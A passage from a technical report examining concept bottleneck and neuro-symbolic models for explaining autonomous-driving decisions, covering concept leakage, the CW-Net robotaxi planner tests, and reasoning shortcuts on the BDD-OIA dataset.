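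The explanations list the concepts that CLIP scored highest for the frame. When the gap was under 10 metres, these were typically captions about vehicles close by or in the lane ahead. When it was over 50 metres, they included "a clear view" and "at night". The lists don't draw on the second part of the model, the Longformer, which is not linear and so has no fixed weight for each score.

The lists were partly accurate as descriptions of the clips. Crowdworkers watched short clips and counted how many of the top three concepts were correct. By majority vote, at least one was correct in 94% of nuScenes clips and 90% of Comma2k19 clips. The individual ratings work out to 58% of concepts correct for nuScenes and 52% for Comma2k19.

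The network predicts the steering and following distance in recordings and never drives a car. Echterhoff and colleagues mainly interpret the steering and following distance as a human driver's choices. One use they suggest is to work out whether a driver left a larger gap because of the traffic or because of a change in preference.

### Seventeen explanations for a driver's next manoeuvre

Karuppasamy, Gangisetty and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Safer and Understandable Driver Intention Prediction*, trained a bottleneck on concept labels. Their network predicts which of seven manoeuvres a human driver is about to make, one of which is slowing or stopping. It explains the driver's decision, although the paper presents the method as a step towards self-driving cars that explain their own decisions. The network needs a driver to work as designed, because one of its two video inputs shows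 what the driver is looking at.

The researchers chose 1,568 clips of 7 to 15 seconds. Annotators watched each clip and picked reasons for the manoeuvre from a list of 17, such as "ego-vehicle is nearing the intersection" (the ego-vehicle is the car with the camera). The labels therefore record what the annotators took to be the driver's reasons. The most frequent label, "a left turn coming ahead", nearly restates the manoeuvre it is supposed to explain.

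An encoder processes both videos and groups similar features from different frames into a few clusters. The bottleneck computes 17 concept scores from these clusters, which a sparse linear layer uses to predict the manoeuvre. Most of the layer's weights are zero, so only a few concepts contribute to each manoeuvre, and each contribution is the concept's score times its weight. The researchers trained all these parts together, using the loss given above.

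With a convolutional video encoder called I3D, the network predicted 74.8% of manoeuvres correctly without a bottleneck, 74.1% with one, and 73.2% with the clustering step added. With another encoder, VideoMAE, the bottleneck lowered accuracy by more than five percentage points. The network predicted concepts much less accurately than manoeuvres. The best version had an explanation accuracy of 31%, a strict measure if, as seems likely, all 17 labels have to be right. Its F1 was 0.49 over all labels together, but only 0.29 when each concept counted equally, because it predicted rare concepts less well.

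The results for different values of λ show how loosely the two are connected:

| λ | Manoeuvre accuracy | Explanation accuracy | Explanation F1, all labels together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 72.1% | 0% | 0.09 |
| 0.1 | 74.3% | 5.7% | 0.14 |
| 0.5 | 73.2% | 28.3% | 0.44 |
| 1 | 70.4% | 30.0% | 0.46 |

With λ at 0, the 17 scores had nothing to do with the concepts they were named after, yet the network predicted manoeuvres about as well as before. Seventeen numbers can carry enough information to predict a manoeuvre whatever they are called. Accurate predictions are therefore no evidence that the named concepts led to them, even in a network that predicts only from the concept scores.

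Peng's master's thesis, *Enhancing Interpretability in Autonomous Driving Models* (2025), comes closer to explaining a car's own decision. Peng added a concept layer to an already trained driving network to give reasons for its control signals. Image segmentation and similar models produced most of the concept labels. The thesis reports accuracy similar to or better than the original network's.

### How a score carries extra information

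Leakage is information in a concept score beyond what the concept's name says. Here is an invented case. A bottleneck has a single concept, "car ahead", and all 200 training scenes contain a car ahead. In half of them its brake lights are on and the correct action is to brake. In the other half they are off and the correct action is to drive on. The encoder outputs 0.95 when the lights are on and 0.85 when they are off, and the second part computes

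apply brakes = S(100 × car ahead − 90)

This gives 0.993 with the lights on and 0.007 with them off, so the action is right in every scene. With a detection threshold of 0.5, the concept is also right in every scene. The screen would show "car ahead" as the reason for braking, although there was also a car ahead every time the network's output was to keep driving.

*Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) measures leakage as the information that the scores *ĉ* add about the correct output *y* once the true concepts *c* are known:

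leakage = *H*(*y* | *c*) − *H*(*y* | *ĉ*, *c*)

*H* is the remaining uncertainty in bits. In the invented case, knowing that a car is ahead leaves an even chance of braking, which is 1 bit of uncertainty. Knowing the score as well leaves no uncertainty, so the leakage is 1 bit.

Joint training favors this leakage. With the usual logarithmic losses, an encoder that outputs 1 in every scene has a concept loss of 0, but the second part can do no better than chance, so the task loss is 0.693. The leaky version has an average concept loss of 0.107 and a task loss of 0.007. Its total loss is lower for any λ up to about 6.4. A higher λ would push the two scores closer together, but the second part could compensate with a larger weight.

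Hard scores, which a threshold has turned into 0 or 1, prevent this kind of leakage. Both 0.85 and 0.95 become 1, which removes the information about the brake lights, so no second part can be right more than half the time. Thresholding also discards real uncertainty, since a pedestrian score of 0.51 counts the same as 0.99, and 0.49 the same as 0. Hard scores can still leak information through their errors, for instance if the encoder outputs 0 for every car with its lights off, but then half the concept's values would be wrong and engineers would notice.

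Leakage in soft scores does not directly affect performance (*If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?*, 2025), so it is harder to notice. It can show up when someone corrects a concept. In the invented case, changing the score from 0.85 to the true value of 1 makes the car brake behind a vehicle that isn't slowing down.

### Is there a bottleneck at all?

*There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega, 2025) traces leakage to the loss, which rewards a score for containing everything about its concept but does not penalise it for containing anything else. In the extreme case, a score could encode the entire image and still predict its concept perfectly.

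To test this, they left some properties of the images off the concept list and measured how much the network's concept representation still revealed about them, beyond what the true concepts would. One data set, Shapes3D, consists of artificial scenes in which the task is to name an object's shape. The floor and wall colours were relevant to the task but missing from the list:

| Network | Uncertainty about hidden colours removed | Shapes named correctly |
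|---|---|---|
| No concepts | 45.5% | 100% |
| Standard bottleneck | 18.1% | 100% |
| Bottleneck with weak penalty | 2.5% | 100% |
| Bottleneck with medium penalty | 0.2% | 32.2% |
| Bottleneck with strong penalty | 0.0% | 30.1% |

The standard bottleneck leaked less than the network without concepts, but only slightly less on CIFAR-10, a set of ordinary photographs (18.5% versus 19.8%). On Shapes3D, the bottleneck removed 21% of the uncertainty about orientation, which was irrelevant to the task.

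Almudévar and colleagues propose the penalty as the remedy. For a concept that is either present or absent, it pulls the internal value behind the score towards +3 in every scene with the concept and towards −3 in every scene without it. Random noise during training masks small differences. In the invented case, the penalty would bring the scores for lights on and lights off closer together.

The weak penalty removed most of the leakage, but the network still named every shape correctly. Accuracy collapsed only when the last 2.5% was removed. Evidently a trace of leaked information was enough to produce the right answer, so a low leakage figure doesn't prove that the named concepts determined the output. On bird photographs, where the concepts carry a lot of information about the species, the strong penalty reduced accuracy much less, from 77.6% to 73.5%. The penalty also made corrections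 more reliable, whereas in standard bottlenecks, correcting many concepts sometimes increased the error.

A low leakage score can mislead, because a model can get one even when its concepts don't explain its output. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025) defines one score for the extra information that concepts carry about the task and another for the extra information they carry about one another. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) calculated both for four kinds of bottleneck. One of them, ECBM, scored almost zero on both because it predicts the label from the image, not from its concepts.

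*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that some leakage is necessary. Concept lists for real tasks are nearly always incomplete, so a network restricted to the listed concepts will be inaccurate. Espinosa Zarlenga trained two networks on bird photographs with only 22 concepts. The network that used only these concepts identified 47.6% of the birds, while one that also used 500 unnamed values identified 73.3%. The two networks detected the concepts almost equally well.

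To keep corrections effective, Espinosa Zarlenga added a loss term that penalises wrong outputs when the true concepts replace the predicted ones. For each species, he compared the five largest weights in the two networks. On average, 4.3 of the five matched, about as many as between two networks of the first kind trained from different starting points. Without the extra loss term, an average of 2.0 matched.

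This is good evidence that the second network uses the concepts in a similar way. It doesn't show how much the 500 unnamed values contribute to a particular decision, and the extra 26 points of accuracy must come from them. These values play the same role as "other" in the invented Network B. Espinosa Zarlenga replies that a partial explanation is still useful, and that a network without leakage is much less accurate and offers no better explanation. That is true for predicting the right answer, but it somewhat understates how well the less accurate network explains its own decision, since its scores and weights account for its entire output.

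### What safety engineers want from the layer

Before a car with a neural network goes on the road, its makers have to argue that it is safe enough. *Applying Concept-Based Models for Enhanced Safety Argumentation* (Costa de Araujo, Balu and colleagues, 2024) examines how a concept bottleneck could support such an argument. Its example is an assistant that hands control back to the driver when it recognises a roadworks sign, so a missed sign is dangerous.

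They used 43 concepts to describe 43 kinds of German traffic sign. The concepts fell into five groups: main colour, border colour, shape, number and symbol. A roadworks sign, for example, is white and triangular, with a red border and a construction symbol. To avoid leakage, they trained the encoder first, converted its scores to zeros and ones using a threshold of 0.5, and then trained the second part on those values. Average accuracy over 50 runs was 97.3%, compared with 99.1% for a network without concepts, so the error rate almost tripled. They attribute the loss partly to the binary scores and partly to a lack of fine-tuning.

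Engineers can set requirements for each concept. For example, they can require a minimum recall for the red border and the construction symbol, as well as for roadworks signs as a whole. They can also measure how serious an error was by counting the concepts the network got wrong. The best network missed only one roadworks sign, and it got only one concept wrong for that sign. The encoder failed to detect the construction symbol, and without it the sign fitted the description of a yield sign.

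Comparing the encoder's concepts with labels also shows when the network reaches the right answer from wrong concepts. The encoder got at least one concept wrong in 342 of 12,630 test images, and the network still named the sign correctly in 57 of these. It named the sign correctly in every image where all the concepts were right.

Engineers also want rules that catch errors while the car is driving. Costa de Araujo and colleagues propose, for example, that every sign must have exactly one main colour and one shape. These rules flagged a sign for which the encoder had found neither a main colour nor a shape. But they only detect impossible signs, so the missed roadworks sign would have passed, because white, triangular and red-bordered is a valid combination. A snow warning that the network read as "keep right", with seven concepts wrong, would also have passed.

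Traffic signs also suit this method unusually well, because a short list of colours, shapes and symbols defines each one completely. Costa de Araujo and colleagues expect much more difficulty with pedestrians, whose features are subtler. A decision to brake can depend on a pedestrian, a wet road and the car behind together. If the list of concepts omits one of these, information about it either leaks into the other concepts' scores or is lost.

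## A concept layer in a real self-driving car

Kenny and colleagues, from MIT and the self-driving company Motional, built a concept bottleneck called CW-Net (short for concept-wrapper network) into the planner of a Motional robotaxi and tested it with a safety driver at the wheel. It is the first concept bottleneck in this report to drive a real car. They released a preprint in November 2024, and *Nature* published the study on 2 September 2026. The simulation results and road-test scores below come from the preprint.

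*Inside the Brain of a Self-Driving Car* (Tomov, 2026) describes the planner as an earlier experimental version that drove competitively but had notable gaps. The gaps made it a good test case, because an explanation could help people find them. Tomov works at Motional and is one of the study's two senior authors.

### Replacing the reward layer

The planner works from data from the car's cameras and lidar, a sensor that measures distances with laser light. A scene encoder turns the data into activations, and the planner considers a set of candidate trajectories. The last layer gives each candidate a number called its reward, and the planner selects the candidate with the highest reward.

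Kenny and colleagues replaced this reward layer with two new parts. A concept classifier *g* turns the activations into concept scores, and a new reward layer *r*′ computes the rewards from those scores. If *h* stands for the activations that go with one candidate, the change is:

original planner: reward = *r*(*h*)

CW-Net: reward = *r*′(*g*(*h*))

According to Tomov, the final stage acts only on the concepts. If so, the scores must differ between candidates, since two candidates with identical scores would get identical rewards. A score for "approaching stopped vehicle" would then describe both the scene and one possible way of driving through it.

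An invented planner with two candidates and a linear reward layer shows how this can work:

| Concept | Weight | Score if the car drives on | Score if the car slows down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approaching stopped vehicle | 2 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| Cruising | 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Close to vehicle behind | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| **Reward** | | **1.1** | **1.3** |

The car slows down because that candidate has the higher reward. The margin is only 0.2, and it comes from two concepts that have opposite effects.

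Training uses two losses. One penalises concept scores that disagree with the labels, and the other penalises driving decisions that differ from the original planner's. According to MIT News, the training set contains 130 million scenes, each labelled with several concepts. The original network stays frozen, so training changes only the concept classifier and the new reward layer.

Freezing protects the parts that Motional had already trained, but it also limits what the classifier can detect, which mattered on the test track. If the frozen encoder receives no information about cyclists, the classifier can't learn to find them, however many labelled examples it is trained on.

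CW-Net also has a parallel version that still drives using the original reward layer. The concept classifier is attached beside that layer as a probe, so its scores have no effect on the driving.

### Similar driving, unreliable concepts

In simulation, CW-Net's driving metrics stayed within 1% of the original planner's. This is a good result for a network that has to pass its decisions through named concepts, but an average can hide rare failures. If two planners do equally well in 990 out of 1,000 scenes and one fails completely in the other ten, their averages differ by about 1%, even though those ten scenes could be the ones engineers care about most.

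The concept classifier did much less well. Its accuracy was 54%, its precision 23%, its recall 77% and its F1 0.31. (Putting the average precision and recall into the formula for F1 would give 0.35. The lower figure probably comes from calculating F1 for each concept first and then averaging.)

The accuracy suggests that the low precision is only partly due to concepts being rare. A single yes-or-no concept with exactly these values for accuracy, precision and recall would be present in about 16% of scenes, and the classifier would wrongly report it in about half of the scenes without it. Scenes where the classifier reports the concept would contain it 23% of the time, compared with about 16% for scenes picked at random. A classifier that always answered "absent" would be right 84% of the time. This is only a rough estimate, because averages over many concepts don't relate to each other exactly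 as the values for a single concept do, and accuracy may mean something else for concepts scored together by softmax.

The figures also cast doubt on reading the percentages as probabilities. If the scores were calibrated, more than half of the scenes scoring above 0.5 would contain the concept. If the detection threshold was 0.5, the usual choice, a precision of 23% means that many high scores are far too high. One possible cause is extra weight on rare concepts during training, which raises recall but lowers precision.

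The preprint's averages don't support MIT News's general claim that the large training set lets CW-Net identify concepts accurately in a wide range of settings. The Rundown's *MIT’s CW-Net helps people spot flawed reasoning in autonomous cars*, a newsletter article on the *Nature* paper, also points to classification errors in the paper's supplementary results.

The planner can drive almost as well as before, even though the concepts it relies on are so often wrong, probably because of leakage, the extra information that scores can carry beyond their names. To choose between two candidates that differ by a few kilometres an hour, the reward layer needs finer distinctions than "close to cyclist" or "approaching stopped vehicle" can express. The difference between a score of 0.61 and one of 0.63 could supply them. The second loss encourages this if it also adjusts the classifier, because any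 scores that help reproduce the original planner's decisions reduce that loss.

This is an inference from two sets of averages, and other explanations are possible. Many candidates may be about equally good on an ordinary road, so a poor ranking would do little harm. A concept's scores may also be too high in general but still higher in scenes with the concept than in scenes without it. Most detections above 0.5 would then be false, but the reward layer could still use the scores well by weighting them suitably.

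Engineers could narrow this down by rounding every score to 0 or 1, retraining the reward layer and running the simulation again. If driving performance stayed within 1%, the planner could work without the fine differences between scores. They could also retrain CW-Net without the concept loss, as Karuppasamy and colleagues did with their network. If CW-Net still drove about as well, good driving would be little evidence that the planner uses the named concepts.

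### Parked cars, a cone and a cyclist

Kenny and colleagues describe three situations in which the test car's behaviour puzzled or misled people. In the first, the car stopped near parked cars. This test used the parallel version of CW-Net, so the original reward layer chose the trajectory. The concept scores may have reflected what the planner was reacting to, but they could not have caused the stop.

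The second was a case of phantom braking, where a car brakes for no visible reason. The car repeatedly stopped beside a traffic cone, and the safety driver thought the cone was the cause. The researchers removed the cone, but the car still stopped. CW-Net's display instead showed the concept "approaching stopped vehicle", although there was no stopped vehicle there. Tomov writes that the planner was "hallucinating" one because of its past training data.

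Removing the cone from the road showed that the car would stop without it, but not that the high score for a stopped vehicle caused the stop. Something else at that spot could have both raised the score and separately led the car to stop. To find out, engineers could replay the recorded scene, lower only that score for every candidate and see whether the planner still chose to stop. Testing Tomov's explanation of where the phantom vehicle came from would take another experiment, with changes to the scene or the training data. He says that the display helped the researchers resolve the problem, but he doesn't say how they resolved it.

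If the score did cause the stop, the explanation correctly gave the planner's reason for stopping, even though there was no stopped vehicle. This helps an engineer look for whatever the planner misidentified as a vehicle. A passenger who reads "approaching stopped vehicle" might look for a vehicle and conclude that the car detected something they missed.

In the third test, the car stopped for a cyclist, as the driver expected, but the score for the cyclist concept stayed below 1%. Follow-up analysis showed that the planner's trajectory would have led to a collision, and that a backup braking system had overridden it. Tomov reports that the driver had already become more cautious around the cyclist after noticing the low score.

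The published accounts differ on whether the car detected the cyclist. MIT News says that the model "wasn't properly configured to detect the cyclist", whereas Tomov says that the vehicle detected the cyclist properly. The Rundown explains that the perception system had detected the cyclist, but nobody had set up the experimental planner, which chose the car's path, to take cyclists as an input.

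The planner's lack of information about cyclists may also explain the number on the display. A classifier without that information minimizes the usual logarithmic loss by giving every scene the same score, the share of training scenes labelled with the concept. If cyclists are close by in fewer than 1% of those scenes, the score stays below 1% whether or not a cyclist is on the road. In practice it would vary a little, since cyclists are more common in some surroundings than in others.

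A score below 1% can therefore mean that there is no cyclist, or that the planner cannot notice one. The safety driver could tell these apart only because he could see the cyclist. If a van had hidden the cyclist, the same score would have looked reassuring. Even with the cyclist in view, the low score was only a reason to suspect the planner, because the classifier also misses about a quarter of the concepts that are present. The follow-up analysis settled whether the planner or the classifier was at fault.

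### When "approaching stopped vehicle" passed 0.5

Across the tests, the car tended to slow down when the score for "approaching stopped vehicle" spiked above 0.5, but CW-Net has no rule that the car brakes above 0.5. Its reward layer compares candidates using all their concept scores and doesn't check whether any one score has passed a fixed value.

In the invented planner, with the other scores as in the table, the decision threshold for "approaching stopped vehicle" happens to be 0.5, so the car slows down once the slower candidate's score exceeds 0.5. If another car is close behind, so that "close to vehicle behind" scores 0.6 if the car slows and 0.2 if it drives on, the decision threshold rises to 0.7. A car with a score of 0.6 for "approaching stopped vehicle" therefore slows down in the first scene but drives on in the second.

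The real car could also have slowed at every spike for other reasons. A score that jumps from 0.1 to 0.9 passes 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7 almost at once, so a few sharp spikes can't show which value mattered, if any did. The direction of the effect is also uncertain. People usually slow down as they approach a stopped vehicle, so most training scenes with this label probably show a slowing car. A classifier trained on them may raise the score partly because the car, or the candidate trajectory, is already slowing.

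Engineers would learn more from the correlation if they counted how often the car slowed without a spike in the score, and how often the score spiked while the car kept its speed. To get from the correlation to a decision threshold, they would have to intervene on the score in many recorded scenes, and they would probably find a range of values.

The correlation could still be useful to a safety driver. If the spike comes before the braking, it is an early warning whether or not it causes the braking. The driver only has to know that the warning is less reliable in places unlike the test track.

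### Reading the dashboard

The display lists concepts with percentages while the car drives. According to The Rundown, the project page says that drivers needed time to interpret these probabilities, and that a production display would have to avoid distracting them. If a driver looks at a percentage for two seconds at 30 km/h, the car travels about 17 metres.

A concept's influence on the decision depends on its weight in the reward layer and on how its score differs between candidates. A concept that scores 90% for every candidate has no influence. Besides reading "close to cyclist 60%" as a probability, a driver might mistakenly think the cyclist accounts for 60% of the decision.

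A display for engineers could show each concept's contribution to the choice instead. In the invented planner, "approaching stopped vehicle" favours slowing down by 2 × (0.6 − 0.1) = 1.0, while "cruising" favours driving on by 1 × (0.9 − 0.1) = 0.8. The difference is the margin of 0.2. An engineer could see from these numbers why the car slowed down instead of driving on, but a driver would need even longer to take them in. They would also be harder to compare with the view through the windscreen, and the driver noticed the problem with the cyclist by making that comparison.

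Kenny and colleagues also tested the explanations on people outside the car. In the preprint's online study of 120 participants, average agreement with a mistaken belief about the car's behaviour was 5.46 without the concept explanations and 3.37 with them. That is a large shift away from the wrong answer, but it is weaker evidence that people had found the right one, because any credible alternative makes a person less sure of a first guess. A control group given plausible but false concepts would show how much of the shift came from the explanations being right.

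The Rundown describes two online studies in the *Nature* version. The first had nine experts from Motional and 30 other participants, so it could detect only a large difference between the two groups. The second compared concept explanations with information about speed and steering, using answers from 99 people who had passed attention checks. Kenny and colleagues report that the concepts helped people predict the vehicle's behaviour, including during surprising events.

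This comparison is a stronger test than comparing an explanation with no explanation. Any extra numbers on the screen might help people predict better, and speed and steering are clearly relevant to what a car will do next. If concepts still help more than speed and steering do, their content probably matters.

The study with 99 people used recordings from public roads in which a person drove the car, so the concept scores did not determine the movements that participants saw. The scores may have helped people predict those movements by drawing attention to relevant things in the scene, such as a stopped vehicle. That would be useful, but an accurate list of nearby objects might help in the same way without any link to a planner. The road tests are closer to situations where people have to understand a planner's mistakes, but they cover only a few situations. None of the studies measured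 whether the explanations prevent crashes.

### How far causal faithfulness goes

Kenny told MIT News that CW-Net is "causally faithful in how it makes decisions", which is true of one link in the planner. Tomov goes further and writes that if the car brakes, "it's because a given concept triggered it", which is too strong.

The concept scores feed into the rewards. In the version where the scores replace the old reward layer's input, the planner can't rank the same candidates differently unless some score changes. An explanation written after the decision, or a probe attached beside the network, doesn't guarantee this. Anyone with access to CW-Net can change a score and calculate what the planner would have chosen.

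The guarantee covers all the scores together, but a person looking at the dashboard wants to know about one of them. The concept with the highest score may have had little effect on the car's choice. Similarly, in the simulated racing study mentioned earlier, the concept that was present accounted for only a third of the measured effect.

Part of the decision is also made before the concept scores are used, because the planner can choose only from the candidates it has. If every candidate slows the car, it will slow down whatever the scores are, and the scores explain at most why the planner chose one way of slowing over another. An engineer investigating an unexpected stop should therefore check whether any candidate would have kept the car going.

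The scores also don't show what caused them. The frozen encoder and the concept classifier produced the phantom vehicle beside the cone, and both are as hard to interpret as the original planner. CW-Net reduces the question of why the car stopped to the question of why the score for a stopped vehicle was so high. The second question is narrower and easier to investigate, for instance by editing the scene as Gagvani and colleagues did with traffic lights.

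The guarantee also doesn't ensure that the names are accurate. A score labelled "approaching stopped vehicle" determines the reward just as strictly if it also encodes the car's own deceleration or the look of a particular stretch of track. Precision is 23%, so a user has good reason to check each name before relying on it. Leakage would make the problem worse, because the part of the score that changes the decision might be the part the name doesn't describe.

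The cyclist test is the clearest counterexample to Tomov's statement. The car braked without any concept triggering it, because the backup system acts outside the planner. The explanation was still useful, since the driver noticed that the expected concept was missing. But the dashboard had no entry for the backup system. A line reading "emergency braking active" would have shown him what the follow-up analysis later found, without requiring a concept classifier.

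According to the project page, as reported by The Rundown, CW-Net is a proof of concept, tested in a limited number of scenarios and with one type of planner. MIT News reports that the researchers may extend it to more concepts and try other ways of training it. More concepts would reduce the number of causes that have no name on the display, though each would need enough labelled scenes and an encoder that passes on the relevant information. Other planners may need a different design, because CW-Net replaces a final layer that assigns a reward to each candidate trajectory, and a planner that outputs a single trajectory directly has no such layer.

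## Rules from hazards to actions, and concepts with the wrong meaning

CW-Net learned from data how much each concept counts towards a decision. Engineers can instead write the rules that link concepts to actions, such as "if there is a red light or an obstacle, stop", and train only the network that detects the concepts. Even if the rules are correct, the network can still learn the wrong meaning for a concept, and training on correct actions may never reveal the mistake.

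### Street scenes with actions and reasons

Much of the research on such rules uses the BDD-OIA data set, which Xu, Yang and colleagues introduced in *Explainable Object-induced Action Decision for Autonomous Vehicles* (2020). They took 22,924 five-second clips from a large collection of driving videos. Each clip has at least five pedestrians or cyclists and more than five vehicles. Online workers marked which of four actions were possible: moving forward, stopping or slowing down, turning or changing lanes to the left, and doing the same to the right. They also picked reasons from a list of 21, such as "traffic light is green", "obstacle: person" and "solid line on the left". Models are given only the last frame of each clip.

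The workers marked possible actions because a driver's choice shows only what the driver wanted to do. When Xu and colleagues instead derived the actions from the car's motion data, only 111 of 11,236 training images showed a move to the left.

Their own network predicts both actions and reasons from the same features. Training it on the reasons as well raised its F1 for actions from 0.675 to 0.734, probably because the shared features improved. The network doesn't use the predicted reasons to predict the action, so even a correct reason may have had no effect on the predicted action.

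Later users found problems with the labels. *VLMs Guided Interpretable Decision Making for Autonomous Driving* (2025) shows a scene labeled "traffic light is green" in which no traffic light is visible. *Improving Explainable Object-induced Model through Uncertainty for Automated Vehicles* (2024) removed duplicates and images with missing labels, leaving 11,300 of the 22,924 images.

### From concept probabilities to a decision to stop

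A neuro-symbolic model combines a neural network that detects concepts with fixed logical rules that turn the concepts into an output. Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues (2024), in *A Neuro-Symbolic Benchmark Suite for Concept Quality and Reasoning Shortcuts*, summarise the main rules for BDD-OIA:

green light, or traffic ahead to follow, or clear road → forward

red light, or stop sign, or obstacle → stop

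stop → not forward

A left turn needs at least one reason that allows it, such as a green light for turning left, and none that forbids it, such as a solid line. Other rules link the concepts to one another. The road is clear exactly when there is no car, person, rider or other obstacle on it. "Road clear" therefore adds no information to the other 20 concepts. Xin Xu (2026) confirmed this in *Reasoning Shortcuts and Value Symmetries* by checking every combination of those 20.

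DeepProbLog, a widely used neuro-symbolic system, goes through all possible combinations of concepts and adds up the probabilities of those that lead to the action. Suppose the only hazards are red lights and pedestrians, and the network gives a red light a probability of 0.7 and a pedestrian 0.4. DeepProbLog treats the two as independent once the image is given:

| Combination | Probability | Rule gives |
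|---|---|---|
| Red light and pedestrian | 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.28 | Stop |
| Red light only | 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42 | Stop |
| Pedestrian only | 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12 | Stop |
| Neither | 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18 | Go |

The probability of stopping is 0.28 + 0.42 + 0.12 = 0.82. A quicker way to get it is to subtract the chance that there is no hazard at all:

P(stop) = 1 − (1 − 0.7) × (1 − 0.4) = 0.82

If the car stops whenever P(stop) exceeds 0.5, the decision threshold for "red light" is 0.17 in this scene, but it would be 0.5 if the pedestrian score were 0. Several weak scores together can also make the car stop. BDD-OIA lists six reasons for stopping, and if each scores 0.11, P(stop) is 0.503, so the car stops even though every score is far below a detection threshold of 0.5. Stopping may be sensible if the scores are calibrated and independent, but a screen that lists only detected concepts would show no reason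 for it.

Engineers usually train such a model with labels only for the correct actions, because labelling concepts is expensive. Training adjusts the concept detector until the rules produce the correct action with a probability close to 1. Engineers hope the detector can reach that probability only by learning the intended concepts.

### Pedestrians read as red lights

Marconato, Vergari and colleagues (2023), in *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal*, show that this hope is often mistaken. They define a reasoning shortcut as a way of assigning concepts that fits the training actions as well as possible, although the concepts don't match the ones intended. In their driving example, a car has to stop for red lights and for pedestrians, and the network reads pedestrians as red lights. Later, engineers reuse the concept detector in an autonomous ambulance, which may pass red lights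 in an emergency but still has to stop for people:

| What is on the road | What the network reports | Car's action | Ambulance's action | Should the ambulance stop? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red light only | Red light | Stop | Go | No |
| Pedestrian only | Red light | Stop | **Go** | Yes |
| Red light and pedestrian | Red light | Stop | **Go** | Yes |
| Neither | Nothing | Go | Go | No |

The car acts correctly in all four situations, so its training loss is zero and more data of the same kind would change nothing. The ambulance follows its rules correctly but drives at the pedestrian in two of the four situations.

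In this case the name itself is wrong for some scenes, whereas in leakage a score carries information beyond its name. Neither rounding the scores to 0 or 1 nor setting a stricter detection threshold helps, because the network can give "red light" a score of 0.99 in response to a pedestrian. Nothing in the training discourages this, and a high score makes the correct action more certain.

*Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) traces shortcuts to symmetries in the rules. Swapping "red light" and "pedestrian" in the rule "red light or pedestrian → stop" leaves the rule unchanged, so a network can't learn from it which is which. The ambulance's rules don't have this symmetry because they treat the two concepts differently.

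Marconato and colleagues also count the possible shortcuts. They assume that every combination of concepts occurs in training and that the network can learn to report any combination in place of any other. If *n* combinations lead to the same action, the network can read each of them as any of the *n* without changing the action. This gives *nⁿ* readings, and the counts for different actions multiply. In the example, three combinations lead to "stop" and one to "go", so 3³ × 1¹ = 27 readings always produce the right action. One is intended and the other 26 are shortcuts. For the BDD-OIA rules, the number of readings has 904 digits.

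The number of possible shortcuts doesn't show how likely a network is to learn one. Xin Xu trained models to recognise handwritten digits from the results of arithmetic alone. All 94 shortcuts that appeared involved a product of zero, which occurs when either digit is zero, whatever the other is. Twelve other results also allowed confusions, but no model made them. When Xu changed the rule so that 7 determined the result as zero had, every shortcut involved that result instead.

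An "or" rule has a similar weakness. Once "red light" scores 1, P(stop) is 1 whatever the pedestrian score is, so the network can't learn to detect pedestrians from a scene with an obvious red light. More generally, the effect of the pedestrian score on P(stop) is proportional to 1 minus the red-light score. At a red-light score of 0.9, the effect is a tenth of what it would be at a score of 0. The network therefore learns least from pedestrians who cross while the car has a red light, even though they are common in city traffic.

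### Action scores beside concept scores

Marconato and colleagues tested DeepProbLog on BDD-OIA. A pretrained object detector supplied the image features, a small network turned them into 21 concept probabilities, and the rules produced the actions. The table gives F1 averaged over the four actions and over the 21 concepts, from ten training runs:

| Model | F1, actions | F1, concepts |
|---|---|---|
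| Rules, trained on actions only | 0.714 | 0.394 |
| Rules with entropy penalty | 0.721 | 0.481 |
| Rules with concept labels | 0.682 | 0.605 |
| Rules with both | 0.683 | 0.617 |
| Concepts trained on labels alone, rules applied afterwards | 0.648 | 0.603 |
| Concept bottleneck with extra unnamed concepts | 0.708 | 0.621 |

The entropy penalty discourages the network from overusing some concepts and ignoring others. Anyone choosing among these models by action score would pick the one with this penalty, although its concepts are clearly worse than those of the models trained with labels.

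Shortcuts explain only part of the gap between an F1 of 0.394 and a perfect score. Even with concept labels, F1 stays near 0.6, perhaps because some concepts are rare or hard to see and some labels are wrong. The gain of 0.21 from adding labels is a better measure of the damage from shortcuts. For certain actions, the model trained without labels predicted the same combination of concepts whatever the scene contained, so an explanation based on those concepts would give the same reasons every time.

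Recorded scenes can't easily show what happens when the rules change. Bortolotti and colleagues therefore built SDD-OIA, a set of computer-generated street scenes with the same actions, concepts and rules, as part of a collection of tests called rsbench. They trained five kinds of model under the ordinary rules, then tested them under rules that let an ambulance pass red lights:

| Model | F1, actions | F1, concepts | F1, actions under ambulance rules |
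|---|---|---|---|
| DeepProbLog | 0.80 | 0.49 | 0.62 |
| Logic Tensor Networks (rules in fuzzy logic) | 0.82 | 0.46 | 0.72 |
| Concept bottleneck, some concepts labelled | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.45 |
| Ordinary neural network | 0.93 | 0.44 | 0.47 |
| Model based on CLIP | 0.90 | 0.43 | 0.81 |

Every model did worse under the new rules, and the ordinary network, which had the best action score before, lost about half of it. The size of the drop doesn't follow the concept scores. The model based on CLIP had the lowest concept score and lost the least, while the bottleneck had the highest and ended up last. This may be partly because the concept scores in the last two rows come from probes, which Bortolotti and colleagues warn can underestimate what a network has learned. An average over 21 concepts also gives a misread lane marking the same weight as a misread pedestrian, though only the pedestrian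 matters much to an ambulance at a red light, so the average doesn't predict well how a model will cope with a particular change of rules.

After the two studies from 2023 and 2024, *Can VLMs Reason Robustly?* (2026) used SDD-OIA again to test vision-language models, which process both images and text. When trained directly on the driving task, the models struggled to learn the rules from examples, so writing the rules down is still useful. The same training helped them recognise concepts in unfamiliar scenes, and the paper suggests that neuro-symbolic models could benefit from this.

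### What the remedies achieved

The formulas of Marconato and colleagues also show how many readings survive each remedy. Applied to the example with red lights and pedestrians, they give:

| Added to training | Readings that still fit |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 27 |
| Concept labels for one of the three situations that call for stopping | 9 |
| Concept labels for all three | 1 |
| A requirement that the concepts suffice to reconstruct the scene | 6 |
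| The ambulance's rules as a second task | 4 |

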